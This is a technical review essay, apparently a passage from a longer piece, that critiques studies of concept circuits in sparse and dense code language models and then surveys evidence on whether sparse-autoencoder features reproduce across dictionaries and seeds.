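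Concept fractions can rise or fall from one setting to the next, so repeating that measurement is more informative. But at the two higher thresholds, the consistency level changes the averages by no more than 0.2 percentage points, so there are effectively about five different settings, three at the lowest threshold and one at each of the others. The flat averages also suggest that most strongly active dimensions are active on either at least 80% of the prompts in a set or fewer than 20%.

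Wilam also claims that the ranking of constructs by concept fraction is stable across the settings. A rank correlation would be the obvious evidence, since it is 1 if two settings put the concepts in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. Neither the paper nor the description of the released data on Hugging Face reports one, but anyone could calculate it from the released tables, which contain the counts for all 58 testable concepts at each setting.

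A high correlation over all 58 concepts would not be enough, though. Suppose all 24 node types rank above all 34 builtins at two settings, but the order within each group is random. The average rank is then 12.5 for the node types and 41.5 for the builtins. This gap alone accounts for 73% of the variance in the ranks, so the expected correlation between the two settings is 0.73.

The correlation among the node types would be more informative, and it may not be high. In layer 5, the modular group's concept fraction is more than three times the non-modular group's at the lowest threshold (30.4% and 9.0%), but the two are almost equal at the highest (62.5% and 58.2%). Node types rank above builtins at every setting, so this broader ranking seems stable.

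### Why an intersection might survive

The paper gives the number of pairs as 43 × 63 = 1,276, but the product is 2,709. The 63,800 prompts match 1,276 pairs with 50 variations each, so the study covers only 47% of the possible pairs. On average, each node type appears with about 30 of the 63 builtins, and each builtin appears with about 20 of the 43 node types.

Neither the paper nor the dataset's description explains which pairs are missing or why. Some pairs may not make sensible code. For example, `break` takes no argument, so a builtin can only appear in the code around it. The released masks have labels such as `AnnAssign__abs`, so the pairs would be easy to list.

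The missing pairs matter because a dimension has to survive every pair that a concept appears in, which is easier when there are fewer pairs. The concepts can't all have the same number of pairs, because 1,276 isn't a multiple of 43 or 63. Two circuits could therefore differ partly because one concept appeared in fewer contexts.

Wilam argues that the circuits reflect real structure because an intersection of random sets would soon be empty. For random sets, this is correct. If each set is a random quarter of the 2,048 dimensions, the expected overlap is 128 for two sets, 32 for three, 8 for four and 2 for five. For six, it is

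2,048 × 0.25⁶ = 0.5

With 30 sets, the chance that even one dimension survives is practically zero.

The surviving dimensions are therefore not random, but they may have nothing to do with the concept. Some dimensions could be active on nearly all Python code, and these would survive the intersection for any concept. The layer 5 numbers fit this explanation well. At the strictest setting, the six modular node types have 6 shared dimensions in total, the 18 non-modular ones have 23, and the 34 builtins have 36, which is close to one per concept in each group. A single dimension active on almost any code would explain most of these numbers and would be enough to make all 106 circuits non-empty at every setting. The totals don't show whether the same dimension survives each time, but the released masks would.

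A better control would intersect the masks for about 30 pairs in which both the construct and the builtin vary, such as Break with `list` and Import with `dict`. The dimensions that remain would not be specific to any construct or builtin. If there are as many of them as in the circuit for Break, then most of that circuit isn't about `break`. The masks for individual pairs are public, so this wouldn't require running the model again.

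This problem mainly affects the claim that every concept has a circuit. Dimensions that are active on all code are also active on the checker prompts, so they can't be in a concept-only set.

### Differences between the prompts

Concept-only sets have a different weakness, because the concept prompts may differ from the checker prompts in other ways besides the concept. The most obvious possible difference is the last token, where the study takes all its measurements. The five checker examples for "break" each end differently, with a quotation mark, the word "break", a digit, a curly bracket and a round bracket.

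The paper doesn't report how the concept prompts end. If at least 80% of the Break prompts for every builtin end with the `break` statement, a dimension could get into the circuit just by responding to "break" as the last token. Perhaps only the comments among the checker prompts end with that word. If comments make up about a fifth of the checker prompts, the dimension stays out of B at C = 80% and counts as concept-only, even though it responds only to the word.

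The results at the two higher thresholds are some evidence against this explanation. At C = 20%, a dimension active on a fifth of the checker prompts would just about enter B. If there were many such dimensions, the average concept fraction should be noticeably lower at that threshold, but it isn't. The explanation also wouldn't cover dimensions that respond to an ending that none of the checker prompts have. The released data contain the full text of the prompts, so researchers can compare the endings directly.

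The builtins are another control. Their circuits come from the same 63,800 prompts, which Wilam groups differently. If the concept prompts all differed from the checker prompts in some general way, such as being longer, the builtins should also have many concept-only dimensions, but they have hardly any.

This control doesn't rule out differences that are specific to one construct. In working Python code, a `break` statement has to be inside a loop, so presumably every Break prompt contains a loop. None of the checker examples does. A dimension that is active inside any loop would therefore end up in the concept-only set for Break. Changing the builtin wouldn't remove it, and neither would the variable names or the surrounding function. To test for this, one could use checker prompts with the same surroundings:

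```python
for price in list(prices):
    print("break")
```

Matching prompts with `continue` or `pass` in place of `break` would also help by showing whether a dimension responds to `break` in particular or to any short statement in a loop.

### The six single-statement constructs

Wilam also clustered the concepts by how similar their concept-only sets are, as measured by the Jaccard index. The algorithm starts with each concept in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger least increases the spread within groups, until a chosen number of groups remain. With four groups, Import, ImportFrom, Break, Continue, Pass and Assert formed a single group in layer 3.

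The six statements do very different things. `import` loads a library, `break` ends a loop, and `pass` does nothing. Wilam concludes that their common feature is being single statements with no nested block, and that the model organises constructs by this kind of structure, not by meaning.

The cluster is less distinct in other layers. In later layers, including layer 5, where the concept fraction peaks, the six concepts are spread over at least two of the four groups but are still closer to each other than to other concepts. The clustering uses concept-only sets for all 106 concepts, but only 58 have checker prompts. For the other 48, the concept-only set is presumably the whole circuit, including any dimensions that are active on all code. This could make the 48 look similar to each other and different from the other 58.

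The paper also scores how closely each concept resembles its nearest neighbours by counting the layers in which this similarity is higher than in shuffled data at the 5% level. Break scores highest, with three layers out of eight, followed by ImportFrom and Assert.

The scores themselves are no higher than chance would produce. With 106 concepts and eight independent layers, about six concepts would be significant in two or more layers by chance, and here no more than three were. The more notable result is that the top three all belong to the same group of six constructs, which would happen in about one in 10,000 random draws. These constructs are therefore probably similar in some way, but it is not clear what causes the similarity.

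The lack of a nested block doesn't fully explain the grouping, since a `return` statement has none and Wilam still places Return in the non-modular group. The paper describes that group more broadly, as constructs that need a body, a target or some other structure. Return has to be inside a function, but this doesn't set it apart from Break and Continue, which have to be inside a loop.

Alternatively, the six constructs might stand out because the study measures them closer to their keywords. The keyword is the last token in a snippet that ends with `break`, `continue` or `pass`, and it is close to the end in one that ends with `import math`. A `for` loop needs a body, so other code always comes between its keyword and the last token. Wilam notes that the last token may capture only part of a concept's representation. Measurements at several positions would show whether the cluster depends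 on using the last token.

The cluster also makes the circuits look less dedicated. Constructs can only resemble each other in this way if they share concept-only dimensions, so some of the dimensions that separate the `break` statement from the word "break" must also be active for some of the other five constructs. These shared dimensions could represent something like "a complete short statement", which would be a concept of its own but not a circuit for `break`.

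### The four tiers

Wilam combines these results into a hierarchy of four tiers, from the most concept-driven to the most token-driven. The fractions below are for layer 5 at C = 80%, and for builtins they cover the 34 with checker prompts:

| Tier | Concepts | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 node types without a keyword, such as Assign and ListComp | Not measured | Not measured |
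| 2 | 6 modular node types | 30.4% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 18 non-modular node types | 9.0% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 63 builtins | 3.0% | 0.0% |

This happens because the model needs less structural information when the token already identifies the concept. The name `print` nearly always refers to the same function, while a `for` loop is identified by its keyword, colon and indented body together.

No measurements support the top tier. Wilam reasons that its circuits must reflect the concept because these node types have no distinctive keyword. But an assignment always contains an equals sign, a function call always contains brackets, and a list comprehension always contains the word "for". Their circuits could respond to these tokens, just as the circuit for Break could respond to "break". Wilam's follow-up, *What, Where, and How* (2026), leaves this tier out because there is no keyword to compare with.

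The gap between the second and third tiers is large at the lowest threshold, but at the highest it depends on a single dimension. The builtins' lower concept fraction is the only part of the hierarchy that holds at all nine settings.

### No test of what the circuits do

*CSP-Atlas* contains no ablation. Wilam acknowledges that some concept-only dimensions may be active without affecting how the model handles the construct. The follow-up does ablate some concept-only sets, but in a different, dense model. So we don't know whether removing the Break dimensions from the sparse model would make it worse at predicting code with `break` statements.

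The pruned circuits that Gao and colleagues released for their sparse models could provide a partial test. In one of their 20 tasks, the model has to predict `in` for a `for` loop and a colon for a `while` loop. If the pruned circuit for this task contained many of the concept-only dimensions for For and While, that would suggest that at least some of those dimensions help the model write loops correctly.

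## Do the concept circuits appear in dense code models?

OpenAI trained the model in *CSP-Atlas* to be easy to interpret, so its circuits may not resemble those of ordinary code models. In *What, Where, and How* (July 2026), Wilam applied the same extraction method to two ordinary dense models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (28 layers) and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B (32 layers). The study covers Python and Rust, which gives four combinations of model and language.

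The Python concepts are the 58 from the sparse study that have checker prompts. The 57 Rust concepts are 6 modular keywords, 15 non-modular keywords and 36 "objects", such as `Vec` and `Option`. As before, the units are MLP output dimensions at the last token, and the main measure is the concept fraction.

Wilam concludes that the same concepts have their own circuitry in both models, but that this circuitry is in different layers and grows differently from layer to layer. All of these results depend on a single activation threshold.

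### Only one threshold works

The sparse study used three thresholds and three consistency levels, and every concept had a non-empty circuit at all nine settings. Wilam reports that circuits in the dense models are "trivially full" at a threshold of 0.001. Almost every dimension is further from zero than that on any input, so finding a non-empty circuit is uninformative. At 0.1, concept fractions are close to zero, whereas node types in the sparse model averaged 8.5%. Differences between concepts appear only at 0.5, which is the threshold used in the rest of the dense study.

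The consistency filter has no effect, because every dimension that passes the threshold does so on all variations of a prompt. Wilam takes this as a sign that the dimensions are stable concept detectors. But the result is strange for a dense model, because activations vary continuously and some dimensions should be just above 0.5 on one prompt and just below it on the next. The raw activations might explain why this doesn't happen.

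The nine settings therefore reduce to three, and only one of them gives usable results. The sweep doesn't provide the evidence about stability in the dense model that it provided in the sparse model.

The threshold of 0.5 is also arbitrary. In both models, each block rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it. If you doubled the embeddings and everything the blocks add to the stream, the rescaling would cancel the change and the model would make the same predictions. But every MLP output dimension would be twice as far from zero, so a threshold of 0.5 would select the dimensions that 0.25 selects now. The same threshold can therefore be stricter in some models or layers than in others. Taking a fixed share of the most active dimensions in each layer would avoid this problem.

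### Agreement between the models

Wilam ranked the concepts by concept fraction in each model and compared the rankings. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust, which is far from chance (p < 10⁻⁷) but also far from the same order. The group averages were:

| Group | Python, Qwen | Python, DeepSeek | Rust, Qwen | Rust, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 31.4% | 14.4% | 29.4% | 26.4% |
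| Non-modular | 9.0% | 15.1% | 22.2% | 21.3% |
| Builtins or objects | 2.4% | 6.0% | 20.0% | 18.5% |

The Python correlation may reflect little more than the difference between node types and builtins. If the two groups didn't overlap, that difference alone would give a correlation of about 0.73. They probably do overlap, so the models may also agree within each group, but checking this would require calculating the correlation for each group separately. The Rust result is more informative because the group averages are closer together.

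Both models also received the same prompts. If the concept prompts for one construct happen to differ more from its checker prompts, for example in their last token, that construct could have a high concept fraction in both models. So far, this explains the agreement between the models as well as Wilam's proposal that it comes from the task of predicting code. A second set of prompts, written from different templates, could show which explanation is right.

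The Python hierarchy from the sparse study survives only partly. In Qwen, the six modular statements have more than three times the concept fraction of the non-modular constructs. In DeepSeek the order reverses slightly, with 14.4% for the modular group and 15.1% for the non-modular one. Builtins are still lowest in both models. (The paper also gives their DeepSeek average as 6.8%, but 6.0% fits the overall average of 9.7%.)

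Rust concepts have higher fractions than Python concepts overall, by a factor of 2.9 in Qwen and 2.1 in DeepSeek. Wilam suggests that Rust's stricter syntax makes its constructs more distinctive. The ratio is largest for constructs with low fractions in Python, such as `return` (7.2 times) and `for` (5.1 times). However, Rust's `use` has a lower fraction than Python's `import`.

Much of the overall gap comes from the builtins, though. Without the builtins and objects, the averages in Qwen are 14.6% for Python and 24.3% for Rust, a factor of 1.7. In DeepSeek the factor is 1.5. Python builtins such as `print` and Rust objects such as `Mutex` may not be comparable, so these smaller factors are probably a better estimate of the effect of syntax.

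### Different peak layers

In Qwen, the average concept fraction peaks around layer 19 for Python and layer 17 for Rust, about two thirds of the way through the model. In DeepSeek, it peaks at layers 6–7 for both languages, a fifth of the way through. Because the peaks for both languages fall in similar layers within each model, Wilam concludes that which layers process a construct depends on the model.

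The DeepSeek peak may be based on very few dimensions. For the six modular Python statements, DeepSeek's circuits are nearly empty until layers 10–12. If a circuit at layer 6 has only two dimensions and one is concept-only, its concept fraction is 50%. Qwen's circuits for these statements, by contrast, include almost every dimension in late layers. Both patterns could arise because activations grow with depth and the threshold is too high for DeepSeek's early layers and too low for Qwen's late ones.

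The claim that circuits grow differently has a similar weakness. Qwen's circuits for the six statements spike in size at layers 2–3, and DeepSeek's don't. But when Wilam classifies all concepts by the shape of their circuits' growth, 88.6% of the Python classifications and 85.1% of the Rust ones are the same in both models. So the difference may be limited to a few constructs.

The paper groups these and several other differences into two "processing styles", late and sharp for Qwen and early and smooth for DeepSeek. With only two models, any list of differences can be described as two styles. Wilam acknowledges this and proposes testing a third model, which should, for example, share more dimensions between languages if it peaks early.

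### Sharing between Python and Rust

If a model represents iteration as such, the Python and Rust circuits for it should overlap. Wilam compared seven pairs of equivalent constructs by dividing the number of concept-only dimensions they share by the size of the smaller set, then averaging over layers:

| Construct | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration | 52.5% | 34.0% |
| Branching | 51.7% | 27.1% |
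| Return | 50.3% | 17.7% |
| Type definition | 43.4% | 14.6% |
| Loop control | 33.0% | 28.9% |
| Module import | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Function definition | 14.9% | 3.8% |

The average overlap is about twice as high in DeepSeek as in Qwen, but the seven pairs rank in a similar order in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.79. The paper counts a pair as shared if its overlap exceeds 10%, and all seven pairs meet this threshold in DeepSeek and six do in Qwen. Raising the cutoff to 15% would reduce these counts to six and four, although the paper describes them as insensitive to the cutoff.

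These numbers also need a comparison with constructs that aren't equivalent, such as Python's `for` and Rust's `fn`. Larger sets overlap more by chance, so DeepSeek may share more just because its sets are larger. Chance overlap can be substantial: in the same paper, randomly chosen Rust concepts in layer 14 of Qwen have an average Jaccard index of 0.112. For two sets of equal size, that means they share about 20% of their dimensions, which is also Qwen's average for the seven equivalent pairs. The two figures cover different layers and languages, so this isn't a proper control, but it leaves open whether Qwen shares anything specific to these constructs.

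A different method gives better evidence of shared concepts. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) had CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B translate code between programming languages. They applied each model's final output step to its intermediate layers to see which tokens the residual stream would make most likely at each depth.

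When CodeLlama translated a `for` loop from Java to Rust, its intermediate layers favoured words such as "range", "interval" and "until" at the point where Rust uses two dots to define a range. None of these words is a keyword in either language. The model seems to represent the idea of a range before it produces the Rust notation, but this doesn't show that the idea has its own set of units.

### A cluster of Rust traits

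In Rust, a trait is a set of abilities a type can have. For example, `Copy` lets a program duplicate a value by copying its bits, and `Debug` lets it print the value for a programmer. Wilam clustered the Rust concepts by their concept-only sets in layer 14 of Qwen and found a group of nine: Enum, Send, Option, Iterator, Copy, Eq, Drop, Debug and ToString. Their average Jaccard index is 0.535, compared with 0.112 for random groups of the same size (p < 0.001). If two concepts have sets of equal size, an index of 0.535 means they share about 70% of their dimensions.

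Wilam finds this group striking because the nine concepts belong to four syntactic categories but all relate to Rust's system of types and traits. Three other groups were much less similar:

| Group | Jaccard index | p |
|---|---|---|
| Types and traits | 0.535 | < 0.001 |
| Data definition | 0.199 | 0.035 |
| Memory and ownership | 0.190 | 0.044 |
| Control flow and modules | 0.129 | 0.292 |

The p-values are too small because the groups were tested on the same data used to find them. There are about 9 billion ways to choose nine concepts from 57. A clustering algorithm looks for unusually similar ones, so its groups will tend to have higher similarity than random groups even if the similarities are noise. A fair test would run the clustering on shuffled data too, or check the nine concepts on new prompts. The similarity of 0.535 is high enough that the cluster might well pass, but the two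 marginal groups probably wouldn't.

The membership also doesn't fit the proposed meaning very well. Default, Display and Hash are traits, but they are in the data-definition group, and so is the keyword `trait`. Display and Debug have nearly the same job, turning a value into text. The nine concepts may have something else in common, such as similar prompts. Wilam didn't detect the cluster in DeepSeek, so it isn't evidence of a general way to represent Rust.

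### Removing the concept-only sets

Unlike the sparse study, this one includes ablations, though only for Qwen and Python. Wilam zeroed the concept-only dimensions in one layer and measured the change in the log-probability of a target token. A set of dimensions passes if ablating it lowers this log-probability more on concept prompts than on matching checker prompts, and if that difference is larger than for a random set of the same size.

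The last two columns below show the difference between the two kinds of prompt. Negative numbers mean more damage on the concept prompts.

| Construct | Dimensions | Layer | Concept-only set | Random set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import | 72 | 21 | −0.054 | −0.007 | Pass |
| Try | 473 | 20 | −0.053 | +0.066 | Pass |
| While | 299 | 19 | −0.051 | +0.042 | Pass |
| Assert | 176 | 18 | −0.032 | +0.004 | Pass |
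| FunctionDef | 86 | 20 | −0.018 | −0.009 | Marginal |
| For | 44 | 21 | −0.015 | −0.001 | Marginal |
| Break | 362 | 19 | −0.032 | −0.066 | Fail |

The effects are small. For Import, −0.054 means that the target's probability fell by about 5% relative to the checker prompts, for example from 50% to 47.4%. But when Gao and colleagues ablated a task's circuit in their sparse models, performance on the task collapsed. Qwen may have other units that carry the same information, in the same layer or elsewhere.

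The random sets also weaken the evidence for the larger circuits. For Try, While and Break, they changed the difference by +0.066, +0.042 and −0.066, which is about as much as the concept-only sets did, and in both directions. The paper doesn't report how many random sets it used or how much their effects varied. Import is the most convincing case, because its effect is nearly eight times that of the random set, and a set of only 72 dimensions does less general damage.

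For each construct, the table gives the layer with the largest effect. The best of many layers will look good partly by luck, so the best layer for the random sets should be chosen in the same way.

Break fails even though it has one of the largest concept-only sets. Wilam suggests that the model relies on general context to predict this rare token, so removing any large set at layer 19 does similar harm. That may be true, but Wilam offered this explanation after seeing the result. Break's failure also means that the model doesn't necessarily depend on a concept-only set just because it is large. Removing sets with fewer than about 20 dimensions had no measurable effect.

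The paper calls its test a double dissociation, but it ablates the set for only one construct and compares two kinds of prompt. A double dissociation would compare two constructs, such as While and Try, and ablate the set for each in turn.

### Decodable without a dedicated set

Some concepts have almost no concept-only dimensions, but the model may still have information about them. To test this, Wilam trained linear probes, which are classifiers that add up all the dimensions with learned weights. For the 24 node types with keywords, the probes distinguished concept prompts from checker prompts with 97.6–99.7% accuracy in each of Qwen's 28 layers.

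A made-up example shows how this is possible. Suppose that 400 dimensions each average 0 on checker prompts and 0.1 on concept prompts, and that each varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. A classifier that uses one dimension is right only 54% of the time. If a classifier instead adds up all 400, the averages are 0 and 40, while the standard deviation grows only to 10. A cutoff at 20 is then two standard deviations from each average, so the classifier is right 97.7% of the time.

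However, none of the 400 dimensions would count as concept-only, because each has an absolute value above 0.5 on about 32% of checker prompts and 33% of concept prompts. The difference between checker and concept prompts appears only when the dimensions are summed, and ablating a few of them would hardly affect it.

The probe weights partly match the concept-only sets. Across the 276 pairs of node types, Wilam found a correlation of 0.645 between the similarity of the two types' probe weights and the overlap of their concept-only sets at layer 20, the best layer. Wilam concludes that the threshold captures only part of a more distributed representation.

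The probes may be detecting something simpler than the concept, though. They are nearly perfect even in the first layer, where the model has done very little processing. A difference in the last token or in the surrounding code would be enough for them to tell the prompts apart. The paper also doesn't report the ratio of concept prompts to checker prompts. If there were 1,500 concept prompts and 50 checker prompts for a construct, a classifier that always answered "concept" would be right 96.8% of the time. Even a probe that did detect the concept wouldn't show that the model uses this information.

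### Are single output dimensions meaningful units?

Wilam justified the thresholds in the sparse study by pointing out that the model's MLP outputs contain genuine zeros, whereas standard models have dense values, for which a threshold could be arbitrary. Qwen and DeepSeek also have dense values, so that justification doesn't apply to them.

The MLP output dimensions of dense code models are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no built-in preferred axes. Suppose a concept changes two of these dimensions from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0), so that the first passes the threshold of 0.5. Rotating the whole stream by 45 degrees in that plane, and adjusting the weights to match, changes the signal to about (0.42, 0.42). Neither dimension now passes, so the concept no longer has a circuit, even though the model makes exactly the same predictions.

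Training might still favour some axes. Arora and colleagues found much smaller circuits with neurons than with MLP output dimensions, which suggests that neurons are better units. The most important output dimensions were also concentrated in the last two layers, while the most important neurons were spread more evenly through the model. They tested subject-verb agreement, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with programming constructs.

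The ablations could have succeeded even if the original dimensions were no more meaningful than any others. A direction that represents `import` has larger components in some dimensions than in others, so zeroing the dimensions with the strongest response would remove part of it in any set of axes. Randomly rotating the MLP outputs and repeating the extraction would test whether the original axes matter. If concept fractions and ablation effects stayed about the same, they would not.

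The concept fraction could still measure how strongly the model's response to a construct differs from its response to the keyword alone. A strong difference should push more dimensions over the threshold, even if no single dimension means anything on its own. The rankings of constructs by concept fraction could then match in two models, even if neither model has a dedicated set of units for any construct.

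### Independent evidence

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated either concept-circuit study. Wilam's code for the dense study, *Atlas2x2* (username piotrwilam), includes 39 automatic tests that recalculate the paper's numbers from the released data. The tests make it easy to check the analysis, but they can't reveal problems with the prompts or the extracted circuits because they reuse both.

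In the closest independent work, Kargaran and colleagues looked for neurons specific to a whole programming language. They selected neurons that are active mainly on one or two languages, but found this difficult for languages that closely resemble others, such as C# and Java.

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2025) tested the same selection method by ablation on Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the neurons selected for Java slightly increased the share of Java programming problems the model solved, from 49.4% to 51.5%. Removing those selected for Python reduced its Python score from 46.3% to 42.8%, but its JavaScript score fell further, from 40.9% to 26.0%. A set of neurons can evidently respond mainly to one language and matter more for another.

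They then scored each neuron by how active it is and how much a change in its activation would affect the model's predictions:

score = average of |activation| × |slope of the loss|

A neuron counts as specific to a language if it is among the top 1% and its score for that language is at least 1.5 times its score for any other. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, ablating one language's neurons sharply reduced performance in that language and had little effect on the others. Yin and colleagues used random sets of neurons of the same size as a control.

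This is stronger evidence of specialised units than the small effects for Import or While, but a language is a much broader category than a construct. Each language also has its own keywords and punctuation, so the neurons may respond to those. Wilam's method selects units by activity alone, much like the selection method that failed here. A natural next step for concept circuits would be to select units by both activity and the slope of the loss, preferably using neurons instead of MLP output dimensions.

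## Do circuits stay the same when the extraction method changes?

A circuit for loops should depend mainly on the model, not on the method used to find it. Wilam's studies test this only by varying two thresholds, and many circuit papers rely on a single dictionary. Researchers could also vary the dictionary's size, sparsity or random seed, change how they estimate each unit's effect, or even retrain the model from a new seed. Some of these tests are much easier to pass than others.

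### Thresholds

Changing the threshold is the easiest test but also the weakest. A stricter threshold may remove units without adding any, as with the nine settings in *CSP-Atlas*, in which case some agreement is guaranteed.

A sweep over an extraction method's settings can show that a circuit's size jumps at some threshold, or that a conclusion reverses. It is more informative when the algorithm runs a new search at each setting, as pruning does, because the smaller circuit then doesn't have to be a subset of the larger one. But every setting uses the same units, so a sweep can't show that the units were a bad choice.

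### Matching features between dictionaries

Comparing circuits from two dictionaries requires a way to recognise the same feature in both. The numbering doesn't help, since feature 12 in one dictionary has nothing to do with feature 12 in another. Researchers usually compare directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For each feature aᵢ in dictionary A, they find the most similar feature bⱼ in dictionary B:

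s(i) = maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

A feature typically counts as matched if s(i) is at least 0.7. The mean maximum cosine similarity is the average of s(i) over all features in A.

Suppose A contains the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and B contains (0.8, 0.6, 0), (0.96, 0, 0.28) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarities are:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
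| A3 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

The best-match scores for A's features are 0.96, 0.60 and 0.80, so the mean is 0.79 and two of the three features count as matched. All three of B's features count as matched, because B1 and B2 can both match A1.

The Hungarian algorithm avoids this double use by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, and only two of these pairs have a similarity of at least 0.7. The choice of method often matters little. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the two methods produced almost the same set of matched features, with a Jaccard index of 0.978.

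A cosine similarity of 0.7 is far above chance. In a space with 512 dimensions, even the best of 8,192 random directions typically has a cosine below 0.2 with a given feature. But the threshold is still lenient, because a feature that mixes two perpendicular concepts equally has a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each and would count as a match for either.

### Larger and smaller dictionaries

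Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, compared feature dictionaries of different sizes on a small transformer that writes molecules as strings of characters. In early layers, the mean maximum cosine similarity between the smallest dictionary (2,048 features per layer) and the largest (8,192) was above 0.92, so most features in the smallest had a close counterpart in the largest. Fewer did in deeper layers, where broad features may have split into narrower ones.

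They also wrote the same molecules with the atoms in a different order, for example by starting from another atom. The set of active features hardly changed in the first layer (Jaccard index of about 0.97) but changed more in deeper layers. Larger dictionaries were more sensitive to the order. The model had seen only one standard order in training, so some of this sensitivity may come from the model rather than the dictionaries.

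High similarity doesn't rule out the feature splitting that Ameisen and colleagues found with their "during" prompts. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for loops, while a large one has separate features for loops over lists, strings and ranges. Each of these could have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the general loop feature, which would then count as recovered. But no feature in the large dictionary is active on every loop, so only the small dictionary would give a concept circuit.

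Absorption is a related problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives an example based on work by Chanin and colleagues. A dictionary has a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for the token "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but training favors fewer active features. It can therefore add the information about the letter to the "lion" feature and leave the general feature inactive on that token. The general feature then has an exception that nobody would guess from its other examples.

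In an experiment with Gemma 2B, researchers asked the model for the first letter of words that start with E and estimated the effect of each feature in a dictionary of about 16,000. Averaged over 5,000 prompts, two features had roughly ten times the effect of any other, so a small circuit would consist of those two. But on about 20% of the prompts, a different feature had the largest effect.

These other features were not variants of the main two. Only 6% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either main feature, compared with nearly a quarter of all features in the dictionary. The researchers suggest that absorption or backup features might explain this, but they didn't test either explanation. Either way, a circuit based on average effects would leave out the most important feature on a fifth of the prompts.

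### Dictionaries with different seeds

The seed sets the random weights a dictionary has before training. Changing only the seed is a cleaner test than changing the size, because the model, the data and the number of features stay the same. If a feature then disappears, the cause must be the dictionary.

Early results suggested that features were stable across training runs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed, but it tested only two. Paulo and Belrose mention earlier findings that over 90% of features recurred in GPT-2, but those dictionaries were smaller than theirs and used ReLU with an L1 penalty.

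With larger TopK dictionaries, Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement. They counted a feature as shared only if comparing encoder vectors and comparing decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 for both. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for an MLP block in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

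Some unshared features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its activity well from that description. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words, and their cosine similarity was only 0.10. A clear label is therefore little evidence that another dictionary would contain the same feature.

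Gerasimov and colleagues measured this more precisely by training 96 dictionaries, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a match. They call a feature stable if at least 95% did and unstable if at most 5% did. A typical feature reappeared in about 75% of the dictionaries, but the results depended on the type of SAE:

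| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reconstructs. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k. The L1 penalty gave by far the most stable features but the worst reconstruction. For TopK, raising k from 32 to 80 improved reconstruction but lowered the stable share from 62% to 50%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

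Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much larger effect of k in Pythia-70M. Among three dictionaries trained with different seeds, 64% of features recurred in both of the others at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and only 3% at k = 256. At k = 256, nearly four fifths of the features were almost never active, but even among the rest only about 16% recurred. The vectors in this model have 512 dimensions, so using 256 features for each token is hardly sparse. All these comparisons change the seed while keeping k fixed, so they don't show whether dictionaries with k = 64 and k = 128 contain the same features.

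Lim and colleagues also checked whether features with similar directions behave alike. The activations of a stable feature and its match had a median correlation of 0.90 on new text, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. At least for stable features, matching by cosine similarity seems to find real counterparts.

Lim and colleagues could also predict stability from a single dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature, a classifier using six simple statistics ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The best single statistic was crowding, a feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. It ranked the pair correctly 82% of the time, compared with 61% for how often the feature is active. Crowded features were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated ones to be. After they adjusted for differences in scale,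 the classifier was also right 77% of the time on GPT-2. A researcher could use it to flag doubtful features in a circuit without training more dictionaries.

In all three studies, the dictionaries were trained on the data in the same order. This probably makes them easier to match, so dictionaries from completely independent runs might match less closely.

### What unstable features represent

A feature can fail to reappear even though it reflects something real. Some concepts may occupy a plane instead of a single direction. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) mentions the days of the week, which form a cycle, as one example.

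Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle in such a plane. Three features pointing 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point, with at most two of them active at a time. Rotating all three by 60 degrees works equally well, so a different seed may produce the rotated set. The two dictionaries represent the same plane, but each feature's best match in the other dictionary has a cosine of only 0.5, so none of the features counts as recovered.

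Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They spread 80 of the features over the whole space and confined the other 20 to a single plane. Nearly every dictionary recovered the 80 spread-out features, but learned features for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

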